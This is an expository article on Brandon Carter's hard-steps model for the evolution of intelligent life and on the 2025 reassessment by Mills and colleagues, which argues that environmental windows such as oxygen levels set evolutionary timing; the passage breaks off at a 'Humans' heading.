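# The 2025 reassessment of the hard-steps model for the evolution of intelligent life

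## Carter's timing argument and the hard-steps model

The hard-steps model is a simple statistical model of how long intelligent life takes to evolve and how rare it is likely to be. The physicist Brandon Carter proposed it in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (1983). According to the model, the path from lifeless matter to humans included a few evolutionary changes so improbable that they never happen on most planets like Earth. Astronomers, economists and Earth scientists have since used it to argue that intelligent life is rare or absent elsewhere in the universe.

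Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there may have been no improbable "hard steps", and that when each new kind of organism evolved depended on when Earth's surface became habitable to it. They criticize the assumptions that led Carter to his model and claim to offer a justifiable and testable alternative, but they do not claim to have falsified the model.

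### The coincidence Carter noticed

Evolution on Earth took between 4 and 5 billion years to produce humans. The Sun will burn hydrogen steadily for about 10 billion years in total, and Carter took that as the time for which Earth could support life. Humans therefore appeared roughly halfway through. Carter thought the similarity between the two durations needed explaining. Evolution is slow because living things are complex, and the Sun burns slowly because gravity is weak, so one duration could easily have been thousands of times longer than the other.

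Carter then considered a third duration, the average time evolution would need to produce intelligent observers if a planet stayed habitable forever. This time is unknown and could be much shorter than the Sun's lifetime, about the same, or much longer.

Carter set aside "about the same" because it would require a coincidence between unrelated quantities. He thought it worth taking seriously only if strong evidence turned up against both alternatives. He rejected "much shorter" because observers would then normally appear early, so we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. He could see nothing that would have held evolution back for so long.

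The remaining possibility was that intelligent life typically takes much longer to evolve than a star lasts. Most planets would then lose their star before observers evolved, and observers would exist only on the few planets where evolution was unusually fast. Those observers should expect to have used much of the available time, because even faster evolution would be even less likely. On this view, we should expect our own late arrival, and civilizations like ours are exceedingly rare.

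Carter's reasoning depends on a selection effect, which he illustrated with an example. Wheat is disappearing from a barn, and either mice or rats are to blame. A trap catches a mouse, but if the trap is too small for a rat, the catch is no evidence against rats. Similarly, the fact that intelligent life arose on Earth is no evidence that it arises easily, because intelligent observers can only come from a planet where it did arise.

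Carter's argument assumes that the timescales of biology and of the Sun are unrelated, and that nothing could have held evolution back for billions of years. Mills and colleagues dispute both assumptions. If something did hold evolution back, such as a shortage of oxygen, humans could have arrived late even if evolution is inherently fast.

### Why hard steps spread out

Carter thought natural selection could work quickly, estimating that an advantage of about 1% could bring about major changes in humans in less than 100,000 years. To explain why humans nevertheless took billions of years to evolve, he supposed that the path to a civilization includes some steps that depend on rare luck. An easy step almost certainly happens in the time available, so it can be ignored. A hard step was necessary for humans and has an expected waiting time longer than the planet's habitable lifetime. In *Five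 or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), Carter compared this to throwing dice: two sixes in a row are easy to get in hundreds of throws, but hard to get in a dozen.

In the hard-steps model, each hard step has a small constant chance λ of happening per unit of time. Over a time t much shorter than the step's average wait, the chance that it has happened is very nearly λt. If n such steps must all happen, their chances multiply, so the overall chance grows as t to the power n. Requiring the steps to come in a fixed order divides this chance by a constant but doesn't change the power. With five hard steps, halving the time cuts the chance of success by a factor of 32, so 31 in 32 of the planets that complete the sequence do so in the second half of their habitable lifetime.

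Researchers have also confirmed this power law in the ages at which people develop cancer, which typically requires six or seven hard mutations, according to *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021).

The same assumption determines when the steps should occur. Consider the rare planets where all n steps succeeded within the habitable lifetime T. Because the chance of each step grows linearly with time, a step that did happen is equally likely to have happened at any moment. The dates of the steps are therefore like n points placed at random on a line of length T and then numbered from left to right. These points divide the line into n + 1 pieces, which by symmetry have the same average length, T/(n + 1), so step m has an expected date of mT/(n + 1). The last piece is the time left after the final step.

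This result does not depend on the rate λ. Steps with average waits of 100 Gyr and a trillion Gyr take equally long, on average, on the planets where both succeed. The harder step only makes such planets rarer. So the fossil record cannot show which hard step was hardest, or how hard any of them was.

### How many steps, and how much time is left

The best-fitting number of steps, n, is the one that puts the expected date of the last step at t, the date of our own arrival. This gives n = t/(T − t), the time used divided by the time left. With Earth's age of 4.6 Gyr as t and Carter's original T of 10 Gyr, n is 0.85, or about one step.

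Carter concluded in 1983 that there had been one or two hard steps, perhaps the origin of the genetic code and a final advance in the brain. This surprised him, since the fossil record had led him to expect a very large number. One explanation was that Earth's climate could become unsuitable for life long before the Sun died, which would reduce the available time, T, and raise the estimated number of hard steps, n. The other was that most of the famous advances in our ancestry were easy or not really necessary. He called the climate explanation ad hoc and leaned towards the view that many of the advances were unnecessary.

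Later climate work shortened the estimate of how long Earth will remain habitable. The Sun grows brighter as it ages, and a warmer Earth weathers its rocks faster. Weathering locks carbon dioxide into carbonate minerals, so plants will eventually have too little to survive, unless the heat kills them first. The models that Mills and colleagues survey put the end of the biosphere, or at least of land plants, 1.0 to 1.9 Gyr from now. If 1.0 Gyr remains, T is 5.6 Gyr and the best-fitting n rises to 4.6. Carter accepted the revision in his later paper. He put n between 4 and 8, and preferred five steps if our evolution happened entirely on Earth, or six if life began on Mars.

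These numbers are uncertain because they depend on how much habitable time Earth has left and on the chosen starting point. If 1.9 Gyr remains, n falls to 2.4. If only 0.5 Gyr remains, the low end of another range that Mills and colleagues use, n rises to about 9. McCabe and Lucas (2011), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Life in the Galaxy*, counted from 4.0 Ga, when heavy bombardment by meteorites was ending, and got n = 4.

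Even if T were known exactly, a single arrival date would constrain n only weakly. Humans appeared 82% of the way through a 5.6 Gyr lifetime. The probability of arriving at least that late is 18% with one hard step, and the probability of arriving at least that early is about 9% with twelve. Neither would be very surprising. A better estimate of n requires the dates of the earlier steps, and therefore a list of what they were.

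### The five candidates and their spacing

In their 1986 book *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle*, the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler proposed ten candidate hard steps and three criteria for identifying them. A hard step must have happened only once in the history of life. It must involve many genes, because such a trait is unlikely to vanish from a lineage without leaving traces, so one that appears to have evolved only once probably did. It must also be essential to the existence of an intelligent species.

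Mills and colleagues compared the lists in eight publications and took the five most popular candidates as their working list:

- the origin of life (on all eight lists)
- oxygen-producing photosynthesis, which arose in the ancestors of cyanobacteria (five)
- eukaryogenesis, the origin of the complex cell with a nucleus and mitochondria, from which animals, plants and fungi descend (six)
- animal multicellularity (four)
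- *Homo sapiens* (all eight)

Photosynthesis is the odd one out, since it did not happen in our direct ancestors. It qualifies because animals need the oxygen.

They then measured the gaps between the five, using the least disputed evidence for each. The mean gap is 0.84 Gyr. The shortest is 0.5 to 0.6 Gyr and the longest is 1.1 to 1.4 Gyr, so the longest is only 2 to 3 times the shortest. The exact values depend mostly on which fossils one accepts as the first modern eukaryotes. For five hard steps in 5.6 Gyr, the model's expected gap is 5.6/6, or 0.93 Gyr.

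This good match largely explains the model's appeal. One assumption accounts for our late arrival, the long intervals between the great changes in life's history, and the fact that the time we have left is about as long as one of those intervals. In *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, Watson (2025) calls the model a "toy" but defends it, arguing that it also gives the simplest explanation of why we see no sign of other intelligent life. Mills and colleagues themselves grant that the spacing of the changes makes the model more plausible.

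The candidate steps are, if anything, more evenly spaced than the model predicts. If five hard steps fall at random, the four gaps between them will lie within a factor of three of one another only one time in ten, and within a factor of two about one time in 35. Selection may explain part of this regularity, because Watson and Robin Hanson, an economist who has worked on the model since the 1990s, both proposed even spacing as a further test that candidates should pass. A list that people have chosen partly for its spacing cannot count fully as evidence that the steps were evenly spaced.

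McCabe and Lucas found that a list of seven transitions from a well-known scheme in evolutionary biology fit the model poorly. For each transition, they calculated the probability that the model would have produced it by its actual date. A probability near 50% means a good fit. The third transition, the origin of bacteria-like cells, had a probability of 3%, because the first three all occurred within the first half-billion years. Merging those three into a single step gave probabilities between 27% and 70%.

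### A statistical case for rarity

Most of this work assumes that the steps were hard and estimates how many there were. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021), the strongest statistical case before 2025, instead fixed the number of transitions at four and used their dates to estimate how long each should be expected to take. The four transitions were the origins of life, eukaryotes, sexual reproduction and human intelligence.

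The Bayesian method starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible waiting times, and updates it using the observed dates. To avoid favouring any particular order of magnitude, the team gave equal weight to each factor of ten between the time a bacterium takes to divide and 10 billion Gyr. They corrected for the selection effect by dividing the probability of the observed dates by the probability that all the transitions would finish while Earth was habitable.

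The dates are strong evidence against short waiting times, since a transition that took 1 Gyr is very unlikely to be one that normally takes a million years, but they are not evidence against long ones. As the expected waits grow towards infinity, the corrected probability of the observed dates levels off instead of falling to zero. With all four transitions included, only 0.03% of the final weight is on waiting times that give Earth a better than 1% chance of producing intelligent life in time, and nearly 99% is on waiting times that make the chance less than one in a trillion.

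Much of this result comes from the prior, which put 61% of the weight on a chance below one in a trillion before any dates were included. The dates rule out fast evolution, but how slow the alternative is depends on the longest waits the prior allows. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge this. They calculated that, with three transitions, one would have to rule out average waits above roughly 40 Gyr just to put 10% of the weight on a better than one-in-ten chance. They think such a limit is unreasonable, because a transition that needs many independent features to come together by luck becomes exponentially slower with each extra feature. That is a fair reason for not ruling out enormous waiting times, but it does not show that any of the four transitions needed such a combination of features.

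The astronomer Charles Lineweaver objected on different grounds. Complex cells, sexual reproduction and human-like intelligence evolved only in our own branch of the tree of life, he argued, and nothing suggests that life elsewhere would go through the same three transitions. He did not dispute that humans were unlikely. Hanson replied in a letter to Inference (2022) that if Earth is a random draw from the planets that produced a technological species, its chance of producing one cannot be far from what is typical of such planets. He added that if even one in a million civilizations at our level went on to become visible across its galaxy, the fact that we see none would limit how many have reached our level.

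Lineweaver replied that "advanced life" is a class with one member. He rewrote Hanson's argument with species in place of planets, and pointed out that nobody would use the evolution of the Asian elephant to estimate how many planets have Asian elephants. The two agree that creatures like us are probably rare, but disagree about whether the dates of events on Earth are evidence of this. Hanson's inference depends on some broader category, such as species that build spacecraft, whose members could evolve by different routes on other planets.

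Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also described what would overturn their conclusion. If our existence is a reason to favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, fast evolution becomes the more likely answer. A model that explains the long intervals without rare luck would also overturn it, and Mills and colleagues proposed one four years later. The 2021 team tested a version of this idea in which the last two transitions could not happen until there was enough oxygen. Fast evolution became more likely, but with the same prior, over 60% of the probability still fell on a chance below one in a trillion.

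A second independent origin of a transition would be stronger evidence against extreme rarity than the dates alone. The probability of a second origin falls to zero as the expected wait grows, so finding one would rule out the extremely long waits that the dates cannot. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues left multicellular life off their list of transitions because, by the count they cite, it has arisen more than 40 times. The case for extreme rarity therefore depends heavily on the other transitions having happened only once.

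## Why an innovation that arose once need not be improbable

Biologists often judge how easily a trait evolves by counting how many times it did. Image-forming eyes evolved perhaps 40 times in separate lineages, and the biologist Ernst Mayr concluded that evolving them is "not at all improbable". By the same reasoning, a trait that appears to have arisen only once, called an evolutionary singularity, seems improbable. Each of the five candidate hard steps looks like a singularity because it marks the start of a single branch of the tree of life, meaning one ancestor and all its descendants. For example, all animals belong to one such branch, but there should be two if animals had evolved twice.

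Mills and colleagues dispute two inferences behind the hard-steps model: that an innovation found in only one living branch arose only once, and that an innovation that arose only once was improbable. An innovation may have evolved several times but left living descendants from only one of those origins. Or it may have evolved once only because the first organisms to have it kept others from evolving it. In his review of Lane's *Energetics and genetics across the prokaryote-eukaryote divide*, the biologist Eugene Koonin had no doubt that all living complex cells share an ancestor, but he was not convinced that the origin of such cells was a unique event.

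### Origins that left no trace

In 2006 the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij compared 23 innovations that biologists considered unique with 55 that had evolved repeatedly. Live Science reported that most of the unique ones are more than half a billion years old, while many of the repeated ones are much younger. Vermeij attributed this difference to the loss of evidence over time. Extinction can remove all but one of the lineages that made an innovation. If two close relatives made the same change, their genes may since have altered so much that biologists can no longer tell that there were two lineages.

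Evolutionary branches with few species go extinct most easily, and Vermeij found that new innovations often occur in such branches. He looked at traits that evolved repeatedly and fairly recently, such as the labral tooth, a part of the shell that some marine snails use to attack prey. Among the branches with a fossil record, 50 to 75% had five or fewer species.

The age pattern could also mean that early innovations really were less likely to recur. Vermeij and Tracy Thomson later counted 96 unique traits in molluscs. According to UC Davis' *Evolution of New Physical Traits in Mollusks has Declined*, 46 appeared in the first 96 million years of mollusc history and 50 in the next 444 million. Molluscs leave plenty of shells, so lost evidence is a less convincing explanation for them than for ancient microbes. Vermeij now thinks events tend to be unique early in a history and repetitive later.

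The amoeba *Paulinella chromatophora* best illustrates how a second origin could be missed. Plants and algae photosynthesize with plastids, structures inside the cell that descend from cyanobacteria captured more than a billion years ago. Biologists widely treated that capture as a one-time event. Then they recognized that *Paulinella* had acquired photosynthetic bodies from a different lineage of cyanobacteria only 90 to 140 million years ago. Some biologists count these bodies as young plastids because they import proteins encoded in the amoeba's nucleus. Biologists know of only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*, compared with more than half a million species on the older branch.

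Mills and colleagues think that if *Paulinella* had lived a billion years ago and died out, palaeontologists would almost certainly not recognize its fossils as evidence of a separate capture. If it had left no fossils, there would be no evidence at all. Mills and colleagues also suggest that some puzzling fossils from the middle of the Proterozoic (2.5 to 0.54 Ga), which palaeontologists assign to our branch of complex cells, could come from independent mergers of simple microbes.

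Photosynthetic *Paulinella* arose when a complex cell captured a cyanobacterium that could already photosynthesize. Its origin shows that such a capture can happen more than once, but it is weak evidence about how often complex cells arise from simple ones.

The less likely lineages are to survive, the weaker the evidence a single surviving lineage gives that an innovation arose only once. Suppose an innovation arose ten times and each lineage had a one in ten chance of lasting to the present. Given that at least one survived, the chance of finding exactly one is about 60%, so a single surviving lineage would barely favour one origin over ten. If each lineage had a one in two chance of surviving, that figure would drop to about 1%, and a single surviving lineage would be strong evidence against ten origins. Nobody knows the survival rate for innovations that are billions of years old.

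### Innovations that block their own repetition

An innovation can also be easy to evolve and still arise only once. In a priority effect, the first lineage to evolve an innovation fills the available niche. Any later version starts out crude and has to compete with one that natural selection has already refined.

The most detailed example is phototrophy, the use of light for energy, which evolved in two forms. One uses chlorophyll in large protein complexes called reaction centres, and the other uses retinal, a pigment attached to a small protein called a rhodopsin. Both pump protons across a membrane, which stores energy for the cell. A reaction centre typically pumps two to four protons for each photon it absorbs, while a rhodopsin pumps one. But a reaction centre has more than five times the mass, so in bright light rhodopsins give a cell more energy for the same amount of protein.

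Burnetti, Stroud and Ratcliff (2026), in *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy*, calculated the best design for chlorophyll and retinal systems at 1,000 light levels. Chlorophyll did better in dim light and retinal in bright light. The brightest level they modelled was similar to full sunlight at the equator, and the crossover came at about 5% of that. This is close to the level above which retinal is over-represented in the ocean. With both systems present, a crude new system would have no advantage at any light level.

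Burnetti and colleagues argue that the first system did not block the second because chlorophyll systems can also drive the conversion of carbon dioxide into living matter, which rhodopsins cannot do. Even a poor early chlorophyll system could therefore do something new, and it had time to improve. The model implies that retinal systems probably came first, and that any biosphere should have at most two well-developed forms of phototrophy.

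Phototrophy is an unusually favourable case because it evolved twice, which is some evidence that it is not extremely hard to evolve. The model explains why newcomers would lose, but not how often they would appear. Burnetti and colleagues suggest that priority effects may also explain the single origins of life and of complex cells, but they did not model either. Incumbents don't always keep newcomers out. Algae had existed for some 900 million years when the ancestor of *Paulinella* took in a cyanobacterium.

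*The Cosmic Zoo* (Bains and Schulze-Makuch, 2016) describes a related process, "pulling up the ladder", in which an innovation destroys the conditions that allowed it to arise but not those it needs to persist. For example, life began, and probably could only have begun, in an atmosphere without oxygen. Photosynthetic microbes later filled the air with oxygen and destroyed those conditions, but life continued.

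If the first success always prevents a second, we will see exactly one origin whether the innovation was easy or nearly impossible, so a single origin is no evidence of how difficult it was. This removes one of the main reasons for believing in hard steps, but it doesn't show that any of the steps was probable. Mills and colleagues call their alternatives "reasonable, yet poorly explored", and the alternatives fit some of the five candidate steps much better than others.

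### The origin of life and photosynthesis

Any of these explanations could apply to the origin of life. The palaeontologists David Raup and James Valentine estimated that life could have begun at least ten times with only one line surviving. Charles Darwin suggested that living matter that formed today "would be instantly devoured or absorbed" by existing life. Oxygen would also prevent life from starting again, but it only became a lasting part of the atmosphere more than a billion years after life began, so it cannot explain why no second form of life took hold before then.

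None of this indicates how hard it was for life to originate the first time. Bains and Schulze-Makuch, who think most of the later steps were likely, treat the probability of life originating as unknown. Even Watson, who defends the hard-steps model, is not certain that the origin of life was particularly unlikely.

*Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why some evolutionary steps may be hard, without relying on how many times they occurred. The genetic code matches sequences of DNA to the amino acids that make up proteins. Cells need molecular machinery to read the code, but they can build that machinery only by reading instructions written in the same code.

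In the notation of Prokopenko and colleagues, the code C specifies an interpreter, I = f(C), and the organism that the interpreter helps to build preserves and copies the code, C = g(I). A working system must satisfy both equations at once. They conjecture that evolution can reach such a system only along a narrow path, and that small deviations from the path grow. Whether this implies a very long wait depends on whether a crude code and a crude interpreter could have improved each other in small stages, which would make the circularity much less of an obstacle.

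Watson argues that oxygen-producing photosynthesis was a hard step, partly because of its biochemistry. The process couples two different light-driven systems and needs a unique catalyst to split water. Several groups of bacteria photosynthesize without producing oxygen, but only cyanobacteria evolved the version that does, and all plants and algae acquired it from them. Yet Watson and Tim Lenton speculated in a 2011 book that the first cyanobacteria may have outcompeted potential rivals "before they had time to get the biochemistry right".

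Bains and Schulze-Makuch see a hint of such a priority effect in cyanobacteria, which capture carbon dioxide by the least efficient of six known pathways. This suggests that cyanobacteria succeeded because they were the first to split water rather than because they were good at everything else. But Bains and Schulze-Makuch call this argument weak and accept that the evolution of water splitting may have been improbable. The phototrophy model does not resolve this, because it compares how well different systems capture energy, not how hard it was for water splitting to evolve. Oxygen-producing photosynthesis is perhaps the strongest candidate on the list for a hard step.

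### Complex cells and animals

Complex cells most likely arose from a merger between a bacterium, which became the mitochondrion, and an archaeon, a member of the other main group of simple microbes. Bains and Schulze-Makuch point out that cells often live inside other cells. Nitrogen-fixing bacteria live in plant roots, algae live in corals, and bacteria inside 10 to 15% of insects supply them with nutrients. Some bacteria even live inside other bacteria. Capturing a bacterium was therefore probably not the hard part of evolving complex cells.

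Most of these hosts already have complex cells, though, and the hard step may have come earlier. Watson raises the possibility that it was phagocytosis, the ability to engulf prey, which only complex cells have. If so, captures would be frequent because the hard step had already happened, and their frequency wouldn't show that it was easy.

Watson also doubts his own candidate, complex cells. They appeared comparatively soon after oxygen rose, and he asks whether they were a near-inevitable result. New fossils may strengthen that doubt. Donoghue, Lenton and colleagues (2025) report in *Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres* that the palaeontologist Emmanuelle Javaux has described microfossils from northern Australia that resemble modern complex cells, some of them hundreds of millions of years older than the oldest previous examples. They also warn that almost every aspect of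 our understanding of this transition is uncertain.

Booth and Doolittle (2015), in *Eukaryogenesis, how special really?*, argue that calling the origin of complex cells a singularity "lacks rigorous evidential and statistical support". They think other lineages may have come close to the same result and died out, but they reject as "ecologically naive" the idea that our branch outcompeted those lineages to extinction. They therefore agree with Mills and colleagues that evidence may have been lost, but disagree with them about one version of the priority effect.

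The biologist Iñaki Ruiz-Trillo describes an increasingly accepted view that complex cells emerged gradually from populations of microbes exchanging genes. If so, it is easier to see how complex cells could have been likely to evolve, provided that each stage benefited the cells that reached it. The process could still have been slow if some stages brought no benefit until others were in place.

Animals are the least convincing singularity of the five. At least four other groups, including land plants and some fungi, evolved complex multicellular bodies. Animals differ in that their cells have no walls and can swallow other cells, an ability they use in feeding, immunity and development. Watson adds that animals have far more cell types than plants or algae, and that most of those cells no longer reproduce or feed themselves. *A smartphone analogy to explore the origin of animals* defends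 the usual reading of singularities, arguing that some innovations happened only once because many factors had to come together. That may be true of animals, but almost any group will look unique if described in enough detail. Animals count as a hard step only if intelligence required their particular combination of traits.

### Human intelligence

Mills and colleagues argue that human intelligence is less distinctive than the hard-steps model assumes. Nearly every ability that seems necessary for technology exists in some form in another species. Crows use tools, wolves and dogs follow another animal's gaze, and many species solve puzzle boxes. Octopuses use tools too, although their last common ancestor with mammals was probably a tiny marine worm.

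Mills and colleagues also suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among our relatives, and that humans then drove the others to extinction. Researchers still debate whether humans caused the extinction of the Neanderthals. Even if they did, Neanderthals and modern humans were so closely related that they could have inherited their intelligence from the same ancestor, in which case it evolved only once. Mills and colleagues also note that an industrial civilization from hundreds of millions of years ago might have left no recognizable trace. This is a reason to be cautious about claiming that humans are unique, but it isn't evidence that such a civilization existed.

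The abilities of other animals show that the components of intelligence evolve readily, but the combination may still be rare. Prokopenko and colleagues' other bottleneck is symbolic language. Most animal signals concern the immediate situation, while human language uses arbitrary symbols to refer to things that are absent or imaginary. As with the genetic code, these symbols are useless until others can interpret them. Vermeij thinks language is so useful that it would evolve again, according to UC Davis' *Life, the Remake*. But language is recent, unlike most of the unique innovations he lists, so the loss of evidence over time does little to explain why we know of only one case.

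Watson counts the human combination of traits as an unlikely step because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years. Priority effects don't explain why none arose earlier, since a species cannot crowd out its rivals before it exists. For every candidate step, blocking can explain why the innovation did not happen again, but not why it took so long to happen the first time.

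## Whether Earth's environment set the timing

Mills and colleagues attribute the long waits to the state of the planet. Each kind of organism can arise and persist only while the global environment suits it, an interval they call its window of habitability. They think Earth scientists can easily explain why humans took so long to arrive, though Carter could think of no good reason for the delay. For most of Earth's history, the air held too little oxygen for humans to live in, so on this view humans appeared late because their window opened late.

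An environmental window makes an innovation possible without causing it, just as animals need oxygen but oxygen does not turn single cells into animals. Mills and colleagues accept this, and say that windows explain why an innovation did not happen earlier rather than how it happened. To do without hard steps, they must also assume that innovations evolve fairly reliably once their windows open.

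When an environmental barrier lifts, biologists generally expect several lineages that were already close to an innovation to make it at about the same time. Yet each of the five candidate steps survives in only one branch of the tree of life. Mills and colleagues therefore have to explain this by lost evidence or priority effects, so their account of the timing depends partly on their account of single origins.

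### Oxygen in three stages

Geologists express past oxygen as a percentage of the present atmospheric level (PAL), so today's air, which is 21% oxygen, counts as 100% PAL. Earth's early atmosphere had almost no oxygen. Between about 2.4 and 2.2 Ga (billion years ago), oxygen rose permanently above 0.001% PAL in the Great Oxidation Event. It then remained low for more than a billion years, usually estimated at 1 to 10% PAL, though some estimates are as low as 0.05 to 1%. It settled near its modern level only by 0.42 to 0.40 Ga.

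The first rise in oxygen is the best documented. Older rocks contain an unusual mix of sulphur isotopes that can survive only if the air has almost no oxygen. This signal nearly vanishes after about 2.3 Ga (Kasting and Ji, 2025, *Atmospheric oxygen and methane on the early Earth*).

Mills and colleagues compare this history with the oxygen that the last three candidate steps, and fire, would have needed:

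| Step | Oxygen needed (PAL) | When the air reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Complex cells (eukaryogenesis) | 0.001 to 0.4% | by about 2.2 Ga |
| Animals | about 0.1 to 1% | disputed |
| Long-term human habitation | 53 to 59% | 0.42 to 0.40 Ga |
| Open fire | about 88% | 0.42 to 0.40 Ga |

The figure for complex cells is based on two processes that their last common ancestor probably carried out, breathing oxygen and making steroids. The figure for humans is based on the highest permanent settlements. But humans evolved in modern air, and another intelligent animal might have adapted to less oxygen. The limit for fire doesn't depend on physiology, so it is a better guide to when technology based on burning fuel became possible.

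Mills and colleagues conclude that the environment excluded animals for the first 52% of Earth's history and humans for the first 91%. Earth is 4.6 Gyr old, and these figures assume that the exclusion ended at 2.2 Ga for animals, after 2.4 Gyr, and at 0.4 Ga for humans, after 4.2 Gyr. If the exclusion of animals ended with the Great Oxidation Event at 2.4 Ga, the first figure would be 48%.

These exclusions are a serious problem for Carter's assumption that nothing held evolution back. But they only give the earliest date each innovation could have appeared. If an innovation appeared soon after conditions allowed it, the environment probably set the timing. If it appeared much later, something else did, possibly a hard step.

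### The two oldest steps

Oxygen cannot have delayed the origin of life or photosynthesis, since both happened before the air contained any. The proposed requirements for life to begin are liquid water on the surface and an end to sterilizing meteorite impacts, conditions that Earth first met sometime between 4.5 and 3.9 Ga. Mills and colleagues compare these dates with chemical traces of life from 3.7 Ga and estimate a gap of 200 to 800 million years.

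Life may have begun soon after liquid water appeared on Earth. *The unreasonable likelihood of being* (Endres, 2025) cites evidence of liquid water by 4.4 Ga and an estimate that the last common ancestor of all living things existed about 4.2 Ga. That ancestor already resembled a modern microbe and lived among other organisms, so life must have begun even earlier.

A wait of under 200 million years is fairly weak evidence that life starts easily. If the origin of life were the first of five hard steps falling at random within 5.4 billion years, it would still come in the first 200 million years about 17% of the time. Endres finds the short wait puzzling because he thinks a first cell would have been very difficult to assemble.

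Heat is one proposed limit on early photosynthesis. Modern cyanobacteria cannot grow above 70 to 73°C, and some researchers infer from isotopes in ancient rocks and from reconstructed proteins that the sea surface was hotter than 70°C in the Archean (4.0 to 2.5 Ga). If so, cyanobacteria may have been unable to grow there until the ocean cooled. But many climate modellers put the temperature at 0 to 40°C, which would not have prevented their growth. Mills and colleagues suggest that, in that case, the limit may have been how much exposed land and fresh water there was.

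Photosynthesis remains a strong candidate for a hard step, and nobody can measure how long it took to evolve without knowing which environmental limit applied and when that limit ended.

### Complex cells

Earth had enough oxygen for complex cells from the Great Oxidation Event onwards, and perhaps earlier. Fossils don't show how soon afterwards these cells evolved. The oldest fossils that Mills and colleagues accept as belonging to the complex-cell lineage date from about 1.65 Ga, and the oldest they accept as modern complex cells date from about 1.05 Ga.

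Kay, Spang and colleagues (2025), in *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*, used genes to date the origin of complex cells (eukaryotes). Cells often gain new functions when a gene is duplicated and one copy evolves a different function. The team dated duplications in 135 gene families from the differences between copies, using fossils for calibration. They estimated that the lineage of the host cell, which later took in the bacterium that became the mitochondrion, split from its closest known relatives 3.05 to 2.79 billion years ago. The host took in the bacterium about 2.2 billion years ago, and the last common ancestor of all living complex cells existed 1.80 to 1.67 billion years ago.

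The merger therefore happened almost as soon as the air had lasting oxygen, as Mills and colleagues would predict. This timing is evidence against the merger being a hard step, though a hard step can also happen early by luck.

The rest of the timeline fits the oxygen explanation less well. About 85% of the gene duplications on the host's side came before the merger, including some in genes for the cell's internal skeleton and membranes. The host had been evolving towards complexity for more than half a billion years with little or no oxygen, so the opening of an oxygen window cannot explain the timing of those changes. Another 400 to 500 million years then passed between the merger and the last common ancestor. Either interval could have been a long series of easy changes or included a hard one.

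The dates are also open to dispute. Earlier studies dated the split between the mitochondrion's lineage and its bacterial relatives to anywhere from 2.70 to 0.91 Ga. Speijer (2026), in *Eukaryogenesis*, objects that the merger could have distorted the molecular clock. The host, unlike the captured bacterium, was not used to oxygen, and harmful by-products of the bacterium's respiration would have damaged the host's DNA. The resulting burst of mutations would look like a long period of slow change. The order of events might be right, but many of the host's gene duplications could be much younger than estimated.

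Speijer also asks what happened to the complex hosts that never acquired a mitochondrion. If they existed for hundreds of millions of years, one might expect some descendants, but biologists have found none. The host's closest relatives that researchers have grown in the laboratory have no visible internal compartments.

If Speijer is right, most of the complexity arose after the merger and therefore probably after oxygen levels rose, which would fit the window proposal better. But complex cells would also depend more heavily on a single merger, and Speijer himself describes this version of events as more "accidental". The case for a hard step would then rest on the merger rather than on the slow preparation for it.

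### Animals

Animals needed both oxygen and complex cells, and large animals appear in the fossil record only around 0.6 billion years ago. Whether a lack of oxygen delayed animals depends on how much they needed and how much was available, and both amounts are uncertain. Mills and colleagues describe the minimum for the origin of animals as "essentially unknown". The estimated range of 0.1 to 1% of the present atmospheric level comes mainly from the physiology of living animals.

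Recent work on ancient oxygen mostly suggests a longer wait between sufficient oxygen and the first animals. Kasting and Ji argue that oxygen was at about 10% of its present atmospheric level in the middle of the Proterozoic, at least ten times what animals seem to need. They reason that at much lower levels, volcanic gases would have become the main consumer of oxygen, and the atmosphere would have risked returning to its earlier oxygen-free state. The sulphur record shows no such return.

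Wang and Li (2026), in *Stagewise oxygenation of the Earth’s atmosphere and oceans*, give lower estimates of 0.1 to 1% PAL from about 2.0 to 1.4 Ga, rising above 1% by 1.0 Ga. They rely largely on oxygen isotopes in sulphate minerals, which record the atmosphere more directly than most ocean sediments do. They also date the second major rise in atmospheric oxygen to 1.3 to 1.0 Ga, more than 200 million years earlier than the usual date. Even on these figures, the air held enough oxygen for animals at least 400 million years before large ones appeared, compared with around a billion years on Kasting and Ji's figures.

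Air trapped in ancient salt crystals provides a more direct measurement. The crystals formed in what is now northern Ontario 1.4 billion years ago, some 800 million years before animals and plants, according to the researchers' university, RPI (2025). The researchers found more oxygen in the air than expected, but one of them, Justin Park, told EarthSky that the sample covers a very brief period and may reflect a temporary rise.

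One defence of the idea that a lack of oxygen delayed the evolution of animals is that they evolved in the sea, where oxygen levels rose later than in the air. Wang and Li describe an ocean whose dissolved iron, sulphur and organic matter kept using up the oxygen that entered it. Surface waters had oxygen in patches, and the deep ocean did not become thoroughly oxygenated until about 0.41 Ga. The seabed may therefore have become habitable for animals well after the atmosphere reached the minimum oxygen level they needed.

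The other is that a little oxygen may be worse for large bodies than none. Researchers tested this with snowflake yeast, a laboratory yeast whose cells stay attached after dividing and form clusters. They let the clusters evolve at 0, 27 and 72% PAL. Clusters grew significantly larger at 0%, in yeast that could not use oxygen, and at 72%, in yeast that depended on it. At 27% they stayed closer to their original size, especially in yeast that needed oxygen to live. A likely reason is that scarce oxygen reaches only the outer cells of a cluster, so the inner cells of a larger cluster would not get enough.

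The result may not carry over to animals. Yeast clusters rely on oxygen diffusing inwards, while the single-celled ancestors of animals probably had flagella, whip-like appendages that drive water past the cell. Early colonies could have beaten their flagella together to bring in more oxygen. Those ancestors could probably also survive without oxygen when necessary. The experiment also did not test the most relevant oxygen levels, since 27% PAL is well above most estimates for the period.

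Mills and colleagues list many other conditions that may have changed over time, including nutrients, temperature, salinity and global glaciations. Several probably mattered, but the proposal becomes very hard to refute if researchers can explain any long wait by adding another condition. Mills and colleagues recognize that researchers need to establish each step's requirements more rigorously and compare them with the dates when Earth first met those requirements. Researchers have not yet done this for animals.

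### Humans

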